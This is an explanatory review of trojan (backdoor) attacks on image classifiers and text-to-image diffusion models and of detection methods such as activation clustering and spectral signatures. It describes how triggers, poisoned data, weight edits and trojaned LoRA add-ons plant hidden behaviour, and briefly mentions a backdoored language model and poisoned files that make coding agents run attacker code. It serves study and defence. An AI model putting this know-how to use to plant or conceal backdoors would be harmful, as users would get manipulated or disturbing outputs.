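# Detecting and Removing Trojans in Neural Networks, and Whether the Methods Work on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

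## What is a trojan in a neural network, and how does a text-to-image model work?

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally until a particular pattern appears in the input, and then it produces whatever the attacker chose. Researchers first studied trojans in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and developed most of their methods for finding and removing trojans on those networks. Text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture, came into wide use later and work very differently, so the same methods may not work on them.

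The standard example is a stop sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs from a car and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They did this once honestly and once with a trojan. On ordinary test photographs the honest network averaged 90.0% accuracy and the trojaned one 89.3%, so nobody comparing the two would have had much reason to prefer either. But when a stop sign carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, the trojaned network labelled it a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled that one a speed-limit sign too, with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards, for safety.)

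The stop sign example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The yellow square is the *trigger*, the input pattern that activates the trojan. "Speed limit" is the *target*, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The network learned to link the two from *poisoned data*, extra training images of stop signs that had both the square and the wrong label. The 90.3% is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. The 89.3% is the *clean performance*, how well the network does on inputs without a trigger. Clean performance means accuracy for a classifier, while for an image generator it means the quality of the pictures and how well they match the prompt.

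These are results from 2017, and attackers have since found subtler triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US intelligence research programme that built thousands of trojaned networks to test detectors on. Some of its triggers worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the image, or only in one colour. Others changed the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tint. Attackers can also succeed while poisoning less of the training data. Gu and colleagues reported that their attack on a digit classifier still worked when only 10% of the training images were poisoned; Reese and colleagues cite later attacks that succeeded with 0.005%, or fifty examples in a million.

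### Why ordinary testing misses it

People usually check a network by holding back some labelled images during training and then counting how many it labels correctly. Gu and colleagues designed their attack for a user who does this and accepts the network if its accuracy meets some threshold. The held-back stop signs have no yellow squares on them, so the check doesn't test for the trojan. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner. The trojaned networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the network trained without a trojan, and sometimes it was lower. On digits with the pixel, the trojaned networks gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

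Trying the trigger would expose the trojan, but the tester does not know the trigger, and there are too many possible stickers, tints and pixel patterns to try them all.

The traffic-sign trojans did affect some results on clean images. With the yellow square as trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 82.9%, against 88.3% for the trojan-free network. With a small picture of a bomb as trigger, it was 76.3%, a drop of 12 points, although average accuracy changed by only 3. To notice this, a user would need a trojan-free network trained on the same data for comparison, which someone who outsourced the training because it was expensive does not have.

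The trojan was much easier to see from the inside. An *activation* is the number that a unit in the network outputs for a given input. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before:

a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_{i−1} is the list of activations from the previous layer, w_i and b_i are the weights and biases learned in training, and φ is a simple non-linear function. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in one late layer of a traffic-sign network, separately for clean and triggered images, and found three distinct groups of units that activated only when the trigger was present. They could do this because they had the triggered images. A defender normally doesn't, so much of the research on defences is about finding the same information without them.

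A trojan can also look like an ordinary flaw, because untampered networks make strange mistakes too. An *adversarial example* is an input altered very slightly to make an untampered network misclassify it. Gu and colleagues compare this to a bug, whereas a trojan is put there by an attacker. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a network learns from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit as well. False alarms were a major problem throughout the TrojAI programme because detectors kept flagging networks that were merely inaccurate. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that explains these false alarms. Without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a trojan from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Every detection method therefore has to assume something about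 what trojans look like, for instance that the trigger is a small patch or that it produces an unusually strong effect. If that assumption is false for image generators, there is no reason to expect the method to work on them.

### How a trojan gets in, and what the defender has to work with

An attacker can insert a trojan by poisoning the training data or, with access to the network's weights, by altering them directly. Reese and colleagues add a rarer method, in which the attacker changes the network's architecture. Where the trojan came from matters most to the defender, because it determines what there is to inspect.

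| Where the trojan comes from | What the defender usually holds |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the defender's own training set | The training data, the weights and control over training |
| A downloaded model | The weights and perhaps some clean data, but not the original training data |
| A downloaded add-on for a clean model | The add-on's weights and the base model |
| A model behind another company's web service | Only inputs and outputs |

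Defenders in the top row are in the best position because they can search the training data for poisoned examples. However, Reese and colleagues point out that modern systems train on so much data, some of it from the open internet, that nobody can validate every sample.

Research on trojan removal most often considers downloaded models, and people are careless about checking them. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks, and found 22 entries with no checksum, the digital fingerprint that lets a user confirm a file is the original. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The risk remains. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents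 run an attacker's code.

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes the same situation for image generators. A user downloads a generator, produces some pictures and computes a quality score, typically the *FID*, which is a distance between the statistics of the generated pictures and those of real ones (lower is better). If the score is as good as the publisher promised, the user keeps the model. Like the held-out test in the stop-sign case, this check fails to detect a trojan because none of the pictures came from a triggered input.

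Anyone who has a model's weights has *white-box access*, meaning they can read the weights and record the activations. Some defenders also have a trusted original of the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports on a trojan that Microsoft researchers planted in a language model by changing fewer than ten rarely active units, without retraining. Advanced AI agents could often spot the odd weights when the researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection required comparing the model with the unmodified original, which a defender who has only the suspicious copy can't do. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

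Add-ons matter more for image generators than for classifiers. Users routinely load small files that teach a base model a new character or drawing style, and they can also replace whole components. NIST counts a poisoned component from a supplier as a supply-chain attack in itself. Chou and colleagues mention an earlier attack on a text-to-image system that altered only the component that processes the prompt.

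In the bottom row of the table, the defender has *black-box access*, which means they can only send inputs and see the outputs. They can't read activations or repair weights, but they can still filter or rewrite the inputs.

Many people *fine-tune* a downloaded network, which means training it further on their own data. This can weaken a trojan without removing it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last three layers of a trojaned US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network fine-tuned from a clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. This was a fairly gentle test, because the retraining didn't change the earlier layers, where much of the trigger recognition happened.

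### How a text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture

A classifier takes a picture and returns a label in one pass. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture is left. The best-known open design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). That design is the basis of Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model that many developers have built on. *What the DAAM* (2022), a study of how to interpret Stable Diffusion, divides the model into three parts: a language model that encodes the prompt, a network that removes noise, and a network that converts between images and a compressed form of them.

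Suppose the prompt is "a stop sign beside a red barn". The *text encoder* breaks it into words or pieces of words and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, so the vector for "barn" also depends on other words in the prompt. This matters for trojans because a single odd word or character can change the vectors of its neighbours.

Next, the model draws a grid of random numbers, called the starting noise, which doesn't depend on the prompt. A different draw will give a different picture for the same prompt. This makes trojans harder to measure, because a generator may produce the target from one draw and miss it with the next, while a classifier returns the same label every time for a given image. The grid is also much smaller than the final picture, because Rombach and colleagues run the whole process on a compressed version of the image to save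 computation. If each side is compressed by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64.

The *denoiser* then receives the noisy grid, the number of the current step and the vectors from the text encoder, and predicts which part of the grid is noise. The model removes some of the predicted noise and passes the slightly cleaner grid back to the denoiser for the next step. Earlier diffusion models took from 25 to 1,000 of these steps. In Stable Diffusion the denoiser is a type of network called a U-Net and has about 860 million parameters, compared with 123 million in the text encoder, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). After the last step, a decoder expands the clean grid into the finished picture in a single pass.

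Training teaches the denoiser to predict noise by giving it examples where the answer is known. The training program takes a real image with a caption, picks a step t at random and mixes in the amount of noise that belongs to that step:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

x_0 is the original image and ε is the random noise. The number ᾱ_t sets the proportions of the mixture. It is close to 1 at the early steps, where x_t is nearly the original image, and close to 0 at the last ones, where almost nothing but noise remains. The denoiser then makes its prediction, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the following loss:

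L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, prompt)‖² ]

Here ε is the noise the program added, and ε_θ(x_t, t, prompt) is the denoiser's prediction of that noise from the noisy image x_t, the step number t and the encoded prompt. The subscript θ stands for the denoiser's weights. The squared double bars mean subtracting the prediction from the true noise, squaring the difference at every position and adding up the results. E is the expected value, which is the average over training images with their captions, random draws of noise and random steps. In the compressed version, x_0 and x_t are grids of compressed values instead of pixels, and Rombach and colleagues write z for x, but the formula is otherwise the same.

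This loss uses no class labels and does not score the finished picture. A trojan in the denoiser changes the noise it predicts when the trigger is present, and the effect builds up over many steps. An attacker can target the text encoder instead of the denoiser.

The prompt gets into the picture through *cross-attention*, a kind of layer that appears at several depths inside the denoiser. It computes

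Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each location in the grid has a vector called a query, and the queries are the rows of Q. Each word in the prompt has two vectors, a key in K and a value in V. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key, which gives one score for each pair of location and word. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax function turns each location's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the words' values, and passes on the result, which influences what forms at that location. Where the barn is taking shape, "barn" and "red" should have large weights and "stop" a small one.

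The survey *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes this as a soft alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the image. The weights for a single word at every location form a rough map of where that word affects the picture. The maps don't fully capture a word's effect, because the text encoder has already mixed the words together before the denoiser receives them. But anyone with white-box access can easily record them, and a classifier that only takes images has no close equivalent.

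### What would count as a method transferring

A method designed for classifiers can transfer to generators directly or through adaptation. *Direct transfer* means running the method on the generator nearly unchanged, while *adapted transfer* means keeping the underlying idea and rebuilding the method around it. The two are easy to confuse, but successful adapted transfer is much weaker evidence than successful direct transfer that the original tools are useful.

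Some methods built for classifiers can't transfer directly to text-to-image models. *Trigger inversion* uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that behaves like the hidden trigger. Its classic form takes each class in turn and looks for a small pattern that pushes every image into that class. A text-to-image model has no list of classes, so a researcher must first decide what the search should aim for. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for trojans in diffusion models, goes further and states that classifier defences cannot be directly applied to generators, because generators work differently and have a much wider range of possible targets.

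That is too sweeping, because some methods can be run on almost any network. Fine-tuning on clean data needs only the weights and data, as do many forms of *pruning*, the removal of units or connections from a trained network. Chou and colleagues tried a pruning method from the classifier literature on their trojaned diffusion model. Such methods may not work, though, and there is reason for caution even when moving methods between more closely related systems. NIST notes that most defences were designed for one family of image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked well on images often failed on language, and that moving to a new domain took the teams significant work even when the general approach stayed about the same.

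A removal method succeeds if it lowers the ASR and preserves clean performance. Both measures are needed, because a traffic-sign network that labels everything "warning sign" has an ASR of zero for the stop-sign trojan, and so does an image generator that produces only grey fuzz. Reese and colleagues warn that repair always reduces clean accuracy somewhat, which brings no benefit if the network had no trojan, and that it may only make the trojan fire less often. It also helps to test a network that never had a trojan on the same inputs. In one of the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the yellow square reduced such a network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% simply by obscuring part of the sign. A repaired network may therefore still make a few mistakes on signs with stickers even if the trojan is gone.

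With image generators, someone also has to decide whether a picture contains the target. This is simple when the target is one fixed image, but much harder when it is a style, or a cat where the prompt asked for a dog. Lin and colleagues use other AI models, including GPT-4o, to decide, so the success rates they report depend partly on how well those models judge pictures.

Methods that only detect triggered inputs need a different measure, usually the *AUROC*. This is the chance that the detector gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. All of these figures depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Good results against older trojans don't guarantee good results against an *adaptive attack*, in which an attacker who knows about a defence designs a trojan to get around it.

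## What can a trojan do in an image generator that it cannot do in a classifier?

A trojan in a classifier can only change the label. An attacker of the traffic-sign network could only make a stop sign come out as "speed limit" or "warning sign". An image generator outputs a whole picture, so a trojan can replace all of it, swap one object for another, or remove only the colour. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023), which describes planting several kinds of trojan in Stable Diffusion, points out that a generator has more output to tamper with.

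The trigger also reaches the model differently. An attacker can trigger a classifier by sticking a note on a stop sign, but the user usually writes an image generator's prompt. The attacker can choose an ordinary phrase that users will eventually type. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) also suggests offering people a tool that improves their prompts and secretly adds the trigger. Sometimes the user is the attacker. Zhai and colleagues mention a trigger that makes a harmless-looking prompt produce pornography, which would get past a filter.

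### Five kinds of target

BackdoorDM, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, sorts the known targets into five types.

| Target type | What the model draws when the trigger is present | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | The same picture, whatever the prompt | Any prompt containing "latte coffee" gives one particular picture of a cat |
| Patch | What the prompt describes, with a preset image over part of it | A small landscape covers the top left corner |
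| Added object | What the prompt describes, plus something extra | A prompt for a dog gives a dog and a zebra, or three dogs |
| Replaced object | What the prompt describes, with one thing swapped | A prompt for a dog on a sofa gives a cat on a sofa |
| Added style | What the prompt describes, in a style nobody asked for | The picture comes out as a black-and-white photo |

The fixed-image trojan is the most similar to a classifier trojan, because every triggered input leads to the same output. With the other four types, the picture still depends on the prompt. The added-object trojan is Lin and colleagues' own proposal, and they demonstrate it only with sample pictures, so their work doesn't show how reliable it is.

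These targets require a measure that classifiers don't need. The ASR measures how often the cat appears, but not whether the sofa is still there. Lin and colleagues therefore add a *preservation success rate*, the share of the rest of the prompt that survives in the triggered picture. They have GPT-4o turn the prompt into yes-or-no questions, leaving out the object under attack. For "a young man holding a cat on the street", with the cat as the object to replace, the questions would be whether the picture contains a man, a young man and a street. If two of the three answers are yes, the rate is 66.7%.

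### Where the trojan sits

The earliest attacks put the trigger in the starting noise. In the best-known example from BadDiffusion, an attack by Chou and colleagues, an eyeglasses-shaped pattern makes a generator of celebrity faces draw a cat instead. The attack requires modifying the training procedure as well as the data, whereas standard attacks on classifiers mainly modify the data. Lin and colleagues describe two related attacks. TrojDiff can blend a whole picture into the noise as its trigger, and VillanDiffusion extends the attack to more kinds of diffusion models, including a text-to-image version with the trigger in the prompt.

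Most of this early work concerns generators that take no prompt, and the attacks may work less well on larger images. When Lin and colleagues poisoned half the training images, the average squared error between BadDiffusion's output and the target was under 0.00001 on images of 32 by 32 pixels, but 0.26 on celebrity faces of 256 by 256 pixels with the eyeglasses trigger. They suspect longer training would help.

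Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder. Their trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "о", which looks exactly like the Latin letter but has a different code. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the altered encoder produces the vectors of another prompt, and the unchanged denoiser generates an image from them. In their opening example, a prompt for a boat on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley. One version of the attack discards the user's prompt, while another changes a single attribute, such as the style. Zhai and colleagues object that the attack is limited because it leaves the diffusion process unchanged. A clean denoiser can indeed generate only what it could already generate, but that still includes a wide range of images.

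Zhai and colleagues' attack, BadT2I, changes the denoiser instead of the text encoder. Its trigger is an invisible character, and it comes in patch, object and style versions. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the best attack success rates were 98.8% for a patch, 73.0% for a replaced object and 75.7% for a style. The object version also worked on words that were not in its training data. A model trained to turn dogs into cats produced a kitten when a prompt for a puppy contained the trigger, so the trojan was tied to the meaning of "dog" and not just to the word.

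The cross-attention weights are a smaller place to hide. The keys and values from the previous section come from multiplying the text encoder's vector c by two learned matrices:

K = W_k c,  V = W_v c

EvilEdit, an attack by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), rewrites these matrices so that the trigger produces nearly the same keys and values as the target did in the clean model:

W\* c_trigger ≈ W c_target

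Here W is an original matrix and W\* is the altered one. After the edit, the denoiser receives the target's information whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The edit changes 2.2% of the denoiser's weights and involves no training. In one example, the phrase "stop sign" produces a speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues point out that the problem could spread to other systems if someone trained a traffic-sign classifier on such pictures without checking them first.

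Later attacks build on the same idea. *REDEditing* (2025) also edits the weights directly and adds a constraint that protects the model's other knowledge. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) alters cross-attention to make the trigger a meaning instead of a fixed string of characters, so a defender has no particular word to look for.

The last group of attacks uses the methods people use to customise a model. *Personalisation* teaches a generator a new concept, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of pictures. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into an attack by supplying pictures of the wrong thing, so that a phrase containing "dog" produces a picture of a cat. One variant learns only a new word vector, and another fine-tunes the model.

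In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid a trojan in a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that users load on top of a base model. Their LoRA, MasqLoRA, has about 28 million parameters on Stable Diffusion v1.5, compared with 860 million in the denoiser, and it leaves the base model's weights unchanged. With the LoRA loaded, "a photo of a car" produces a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produces a cat, dog or plane, depending on the version of the attack. The attack success rate was 99.8%. In another test, the LoRA offered an art style and the trigger was "high-quality", a phrase many people already use in prompts. Depending on the style and the kind of content, 75% to 88% of the triggered pictures were violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing, as the attacker intended.

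### How well the attacks work

Lin and colleagues ran most of these attacks under the same conditions on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with GPT-4o as the judge, and then repeated them on v2.0. In the object tests, the trojan was supposed to replace a dog with a cat.

| Attack | Target | Poisoned examples | ASR, v1.5 | Rest of prompt kept, v1.5 | ASR, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Replaced object | 25,600 | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.7% |
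| Personalisation, new word vector | Replaced object | 6 | 88.7% | 30.3% | 67.7% |
| EvilEdit | Replaced object | 0 | 61.1% | 85.3% | 52.6% |
| Personalisation, fine-tuned model | Replaced object | 6 | 51.3% | 60.2% | 4.4% |
| BadT2I | Replaced object | 500 | 40.3% | 82.2% | 8.3% |
| BadT2I | Patch | 500 | 99.6% | 89.7% | 67.7% |
| Rickrolling | Added style | 51,200 | 96.3% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| BadT2I | Added style | 500 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 89.8% |

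Rickrolling has a much higher ASR than EvilEdit, but it kept only 5.5% of the rest of the prompt, against 85.3% for EvilEdit. This is by design. The version tested replaces the user's whole prompt with "A photo of a cat", so the sofa disappears along with the dog. When EvilEdit produces the cat, the rest of the picture usually looks right. EvilEdit also took about 17 seconds and needed no poisoned data, while BadT2I took nearly four hours for the same target.

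Patches and styles were easier to plant than replaced objects. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because patches and styles don't conflict with the prompt. If the prompt is for a dog, a black-and-white picture can still show one, but a model that draws a cat instead has to override a word it has learned to follow.

All eight ASRs were lower on Stable Diffusion v2.0, though those of the style attacks barely changed. Lin and colleagues think v2.0 is more robust because it was trained on more diverse data. The attacks' settings may instead have suited v1.5 better, since Lin and colleagues list only one set for each attack. The two identical figures of 67.7% are probably a copying error, because the preservation rates published beside them are also identical. Newer models can still be vulnerable, since Lyu and colleagues reached an ASR of 99.6% on SDXL, a later and larger model in the same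 family.

These numbers depend heavily on the test. EvilEdit scored 100% in Wang and colleagues' own paper and 98.3% when Lyu and colleagues reproduced it. Lin and colleagues got 61.1% with GPT-4o as the judge and 37.1% with an image classifier that has a fixed list of labels. Wang and colleagues always used the prompt "a photo of a beautiful cat" and aimed for an image of a zebra, whereas Lin and colleagues took their prompts from a collection of photo captions, which describe busier scenes. This difference in prompts probably explains much of the gap. Results for BadT2I's object attack also vary widely, from 24.8% to 75.2%.

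Poisoning only the data, as Gu and colleagues did with traffic signs, has given weaker results in these comparisons. Lin and colleagues tested BiBadDiff, which only mislabels some training pictures, and found an ASR of 34.1%. This isn't strong evidence, because the resulting model was also bad at ordinary prompts. It satisfied 19.5% of GPT-4o's questions about them, compared with 84.5% for the model with BadT2I's patch. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues is better evidence, because the add-on they trained on poisoned data in the standard way still drew good cars, yet had an ASR of 5.4%. They attribute the low ASR to the similarity between "car" and "cool car", which a small add-on struggles to treat as completely different requests. MasqLoRA succeeds because it also moves the trigger's text vector towards the target's.

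None of this would be obvious to a user who checks the model in the usual way, by generating some pictures and computing the FID. In Wang and colleagues' tests, EvilEdit raised the FID only from 16.16 to 16.29.

### What is different for the defender

A defender can search a classifier for a trigger one label at a time, but a generator has no list of labels. Struppek and colleagues note that the target can be anything that someone can describe in words and the model can draw. Searching for a fixed picture would also be quite different from searching for a change of style.

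A diffusion model also produces a new set of activations at every denoising step, so a defender has more to examine for each input than in a classifier, which produces only one set. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that defences built around a single sign of an attack generalise poorly, because different attacks leave traces in different parts of the model and at different steps.

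Some trojans depend on how the user runs those steps. Lin and colleagues changed only BadDiffusion's sampler, the rule for getting from one step to the next. The error between its output and the target rose from 0.02 to 0.36, which means the trojan mostly stopped working. TrojDiff was unaffected. A defender who tests a model with one sampler could therefore miss a trojan that works with another.

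Having separate components also makes trojans harder to find. Checking the denoiser won't reveal a trojan in the text encoder, and checking each component separately may not be enough. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) splits the trojan between the two. The trigger makes the text encoder produce an unusual vector, which activates a second trojan in the denoiser. The target picture would probably never appear if a defender tested either component with a clean partner. Add-ons create more combinations to check. Lyu and colleagues loaded four of their trojaned object add-ons at once, and the ASR was still 91.6%.

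Some trojans leave most of the picture intact and only replace an object or add a style. A fixed-image trojan is fairly conspicuous once it fires, because unrelated prompts all produce the same picture. A replaced object or an added style is much harder to notice, because the pictures still vary with the prompt. The same difference appears inside the model, where Lin and colleagues saw clearly abnormal cross-attention maps with a fixed-image trojan but not with EvilEdit.

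It can also be hard to say what counts as a trojan in an image generator. Honest and malicious LoRAs both tie a phrase to new pictures. The difference is whether the person who downloaded the LoRA knows about the association, which nobody can determine from the weights. Zhai and colleagues add that a model's owner might plant a trojan as a watermark, to prove later that a copy was stolen. Classifiers have a version of this problem with natural trojans, but they don't have a large community of users who add new associations to them every day.

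Finally, there may be no poisoned dataset to search. With EvilEdit, as in the Microsoft experiment with a language model, the attacker edits the weights of a clean model. A defender could therefore check every picture and caption the model was trained on and still not find the trojan.

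## How does activation clustering find poisoned training data?

The usual way to search a large training set for poisoned examples is to train a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples, and then use the network's activations to pick them out. The best-known methods that do this are activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018. Researchers still use them as baselines, although later tests have found many trojans that they miss.

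### Splitting one label into two groups

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the stop-sign attack by Gu and colleagues. In the poisoned data, the label "speed limit" covers two kinds of picture: real speed-limit signs, and stop signs with a sticker. The trained network gives both the same label, but for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by the features such signs share. With the other pictures, it responds to the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the last hidden layer, just before the layer that outputs the label. Their method has five steps:

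1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through it again and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort these records by label and compress each one to about ten numbers.
4. Split the records for each label into two clusters.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned. If so, relabel or remove its images and retrain.

The compression matters because distances between records become less informative when each record has thousands of numbers. Chen and colleagues split the records using *k-means*, which places two centres among them, assigns each record to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

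Suppose 1,000 training images are labeled "speed limit" and 100 of them are stop signs with a sticker. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the last hidden layer has only two units and the network's score for "speed limit" is the sum of their activations.

| Images labelled "speed limit" | Number | Speed-limit unit | Sticker unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speed-limit signs | 900 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
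| Stop signs with a sticker | 100 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Both scores are high, so the network labels all 1,000 images "speed limit". But the points (8, 0) and (1, 9) are √(7² + 9²) ≈ 11.4 apart. In a real network each group would be a cloud of points, but k-means would still separate the clouds if they were small compared with the distance between them.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways to tell whether a split indicates poisoning.

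The simplest check is to compare the sizes of the two clusters. In the example, the smaller cluster has 10% of the images, which is suspicious if clean classes tend to split about evenly. But some of the clean classes split 30/70, nearly the same as the 29/71 split in a class of warning signs that was 30% poisoned.

The *silhouette score* measures how much closer the points are to their own cluster than to the other one. It is near 1 for two tight clusters that are far apart and near 0 when the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Their clean classes scored from 0.07 to 0.11 and their poisoned ones from 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without the poison.

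The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one of the clusters, then use the new network to label the removed images. The defender divides the number that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label. A network trained without the stickered signs labeled "speed limit" should label most of the 100 images "stop". If it labels 95 of them "stop" and 2 "speed limit", the ratio is 2/95, or about 0.02. Chen and colleagues treat a cluster as poisoned if its ratio is below 1. In their tests, the poisoned clusters had ratios of at most 0.13, and the clean ones at least 3.5. The drawback is that the defender has to retrain the network for each suspect cluster.

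This check also reveals the true class of the poisoned images, so the defender can correct their labels and continue training. Chen and colleagues did this with a digit classifier trained on data that was one-third poisoned. Its error rates on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from between 31% and 35% to 1.6% or less. The repair took 14 passes through the corrected images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to retrain from scratch.

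In the original tests, with 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was an invented signature at the end of a positive review labelled negative. The method also worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class. Chen and colleagues think this is because the network had to learn to distinguish the poisoned images' true class from the target class, but never had to learn to tell the merged digits apart.

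These tests were fairly easy because the triggers were conspicuous and a large share of the target class was poisoned. On traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant the trojan when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned, so their perfect score comes from classes that were 15% and 33% poisoned. Later attacks work with far less poisoned data.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. They also take one label at a time. If R(x_i) is the list of activations for example i in a late layer and R̂ is the average of these lists over the whole label, the score is

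τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)²

Subtracting R̂ centres the activations, so each list is an example's difference from the average. The vector v is the top singular vector of the centred activations, the direction along which they vary most. The score measures how far an example lies from the average in that direction, and squaring it treats examples on either side of the average equally. The defender chooses an upper bound ε on the number of poisoned examples, removes the 1.5 × ε examples with the highest scores from each label, and retrains.

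In the traffic-sign example, the average is (7.3, 0.9), a tenth of the way from the real speed-limit signs to the stop signs. All the variation lies along the line between the two groups, so v points along that line. Each real speed-limit sign scores (0.1 × 11.4)² ≈ 1.3, and each stickered stop sign scores (0.9 × 11.4)² ≈ 105. With ε set to 100, the defender removes 150 images, made up of all 100 stop signs and 50 real speed-limit signs.

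Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart:

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is now the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. When 10% of the class is poisoned, the squared distance between the averages must be at least 60σ². In the example it is 130, so the guarantee holds if the standard deviation within each group is below about 1.5. With only 1% poisoned, the requirement rises to 600σ². A smaller poisoned share is therefore harder to find unless it affects the activations more strongly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work when the groups are closer.

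The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger as small as one pixel. Before filtering, the ASR was between 74% and 99.9%. After filtering and retraining, it was close to the error rate of a network trained without poisoned images. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained after filtering, but the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. As with activation clustering, the same calculation didn't work on raw pixels.

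Activation clustering needs the poisoned images to form their own cluster, but with the retraining check it needs no estimate of how many there are. Spectral signatures can work even when clean and poisoned images overlap, provided the poison shifts the activations along the direction of greatest variation. However, the defender must guess ε, and the filter discards images from every class, including those with no poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues later tested both methods on a clean dataset in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022). Spectral signatures removed 15% of the images and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%, while activation clustering removed nothing.

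Both methods also assume that the poisoned images are a minority of their class, and they can fail when this isn't true. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) poisoned 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. This put 5,000 mislabelled images into a class that already had 5,000, so half of the class was poisoned. The ASR was 97.2%. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images, and spectral signatures had an AUROC of 54.5%, barely better than guessing.

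Tamang's version of activation clustering ignores any cluster that contains more than 35% of its class, which probably explains the first failure. Tamang doesn't explain the second, but the formula may. If the two groups are equal in size, the average lies halfway between them, so both get the same score. In the traffic-sign example, every image would score (0.5 × 11.4)² ≈ 32.5. Tamang's other results fit this explanation, since the AUROC was 93.4% when about 9% of the class was poisoned and 81.1% when a third was. If an attacker doubles the size of one class, however, a defender who expects equal classes could notice by counting labels.

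### When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

Both filters rely on *latent separability*, the idea that a network trained on poisoned data represents poisoned and clean examples differently inside. Qi and colleagues tested this idea by poisoning CIFAR-10 with 150 images at a time, using six existing attacks and two adaptive ones of their own. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each filter removed. It also includes SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement of spectral signatures that estimates the normal variation more robustly.

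| Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
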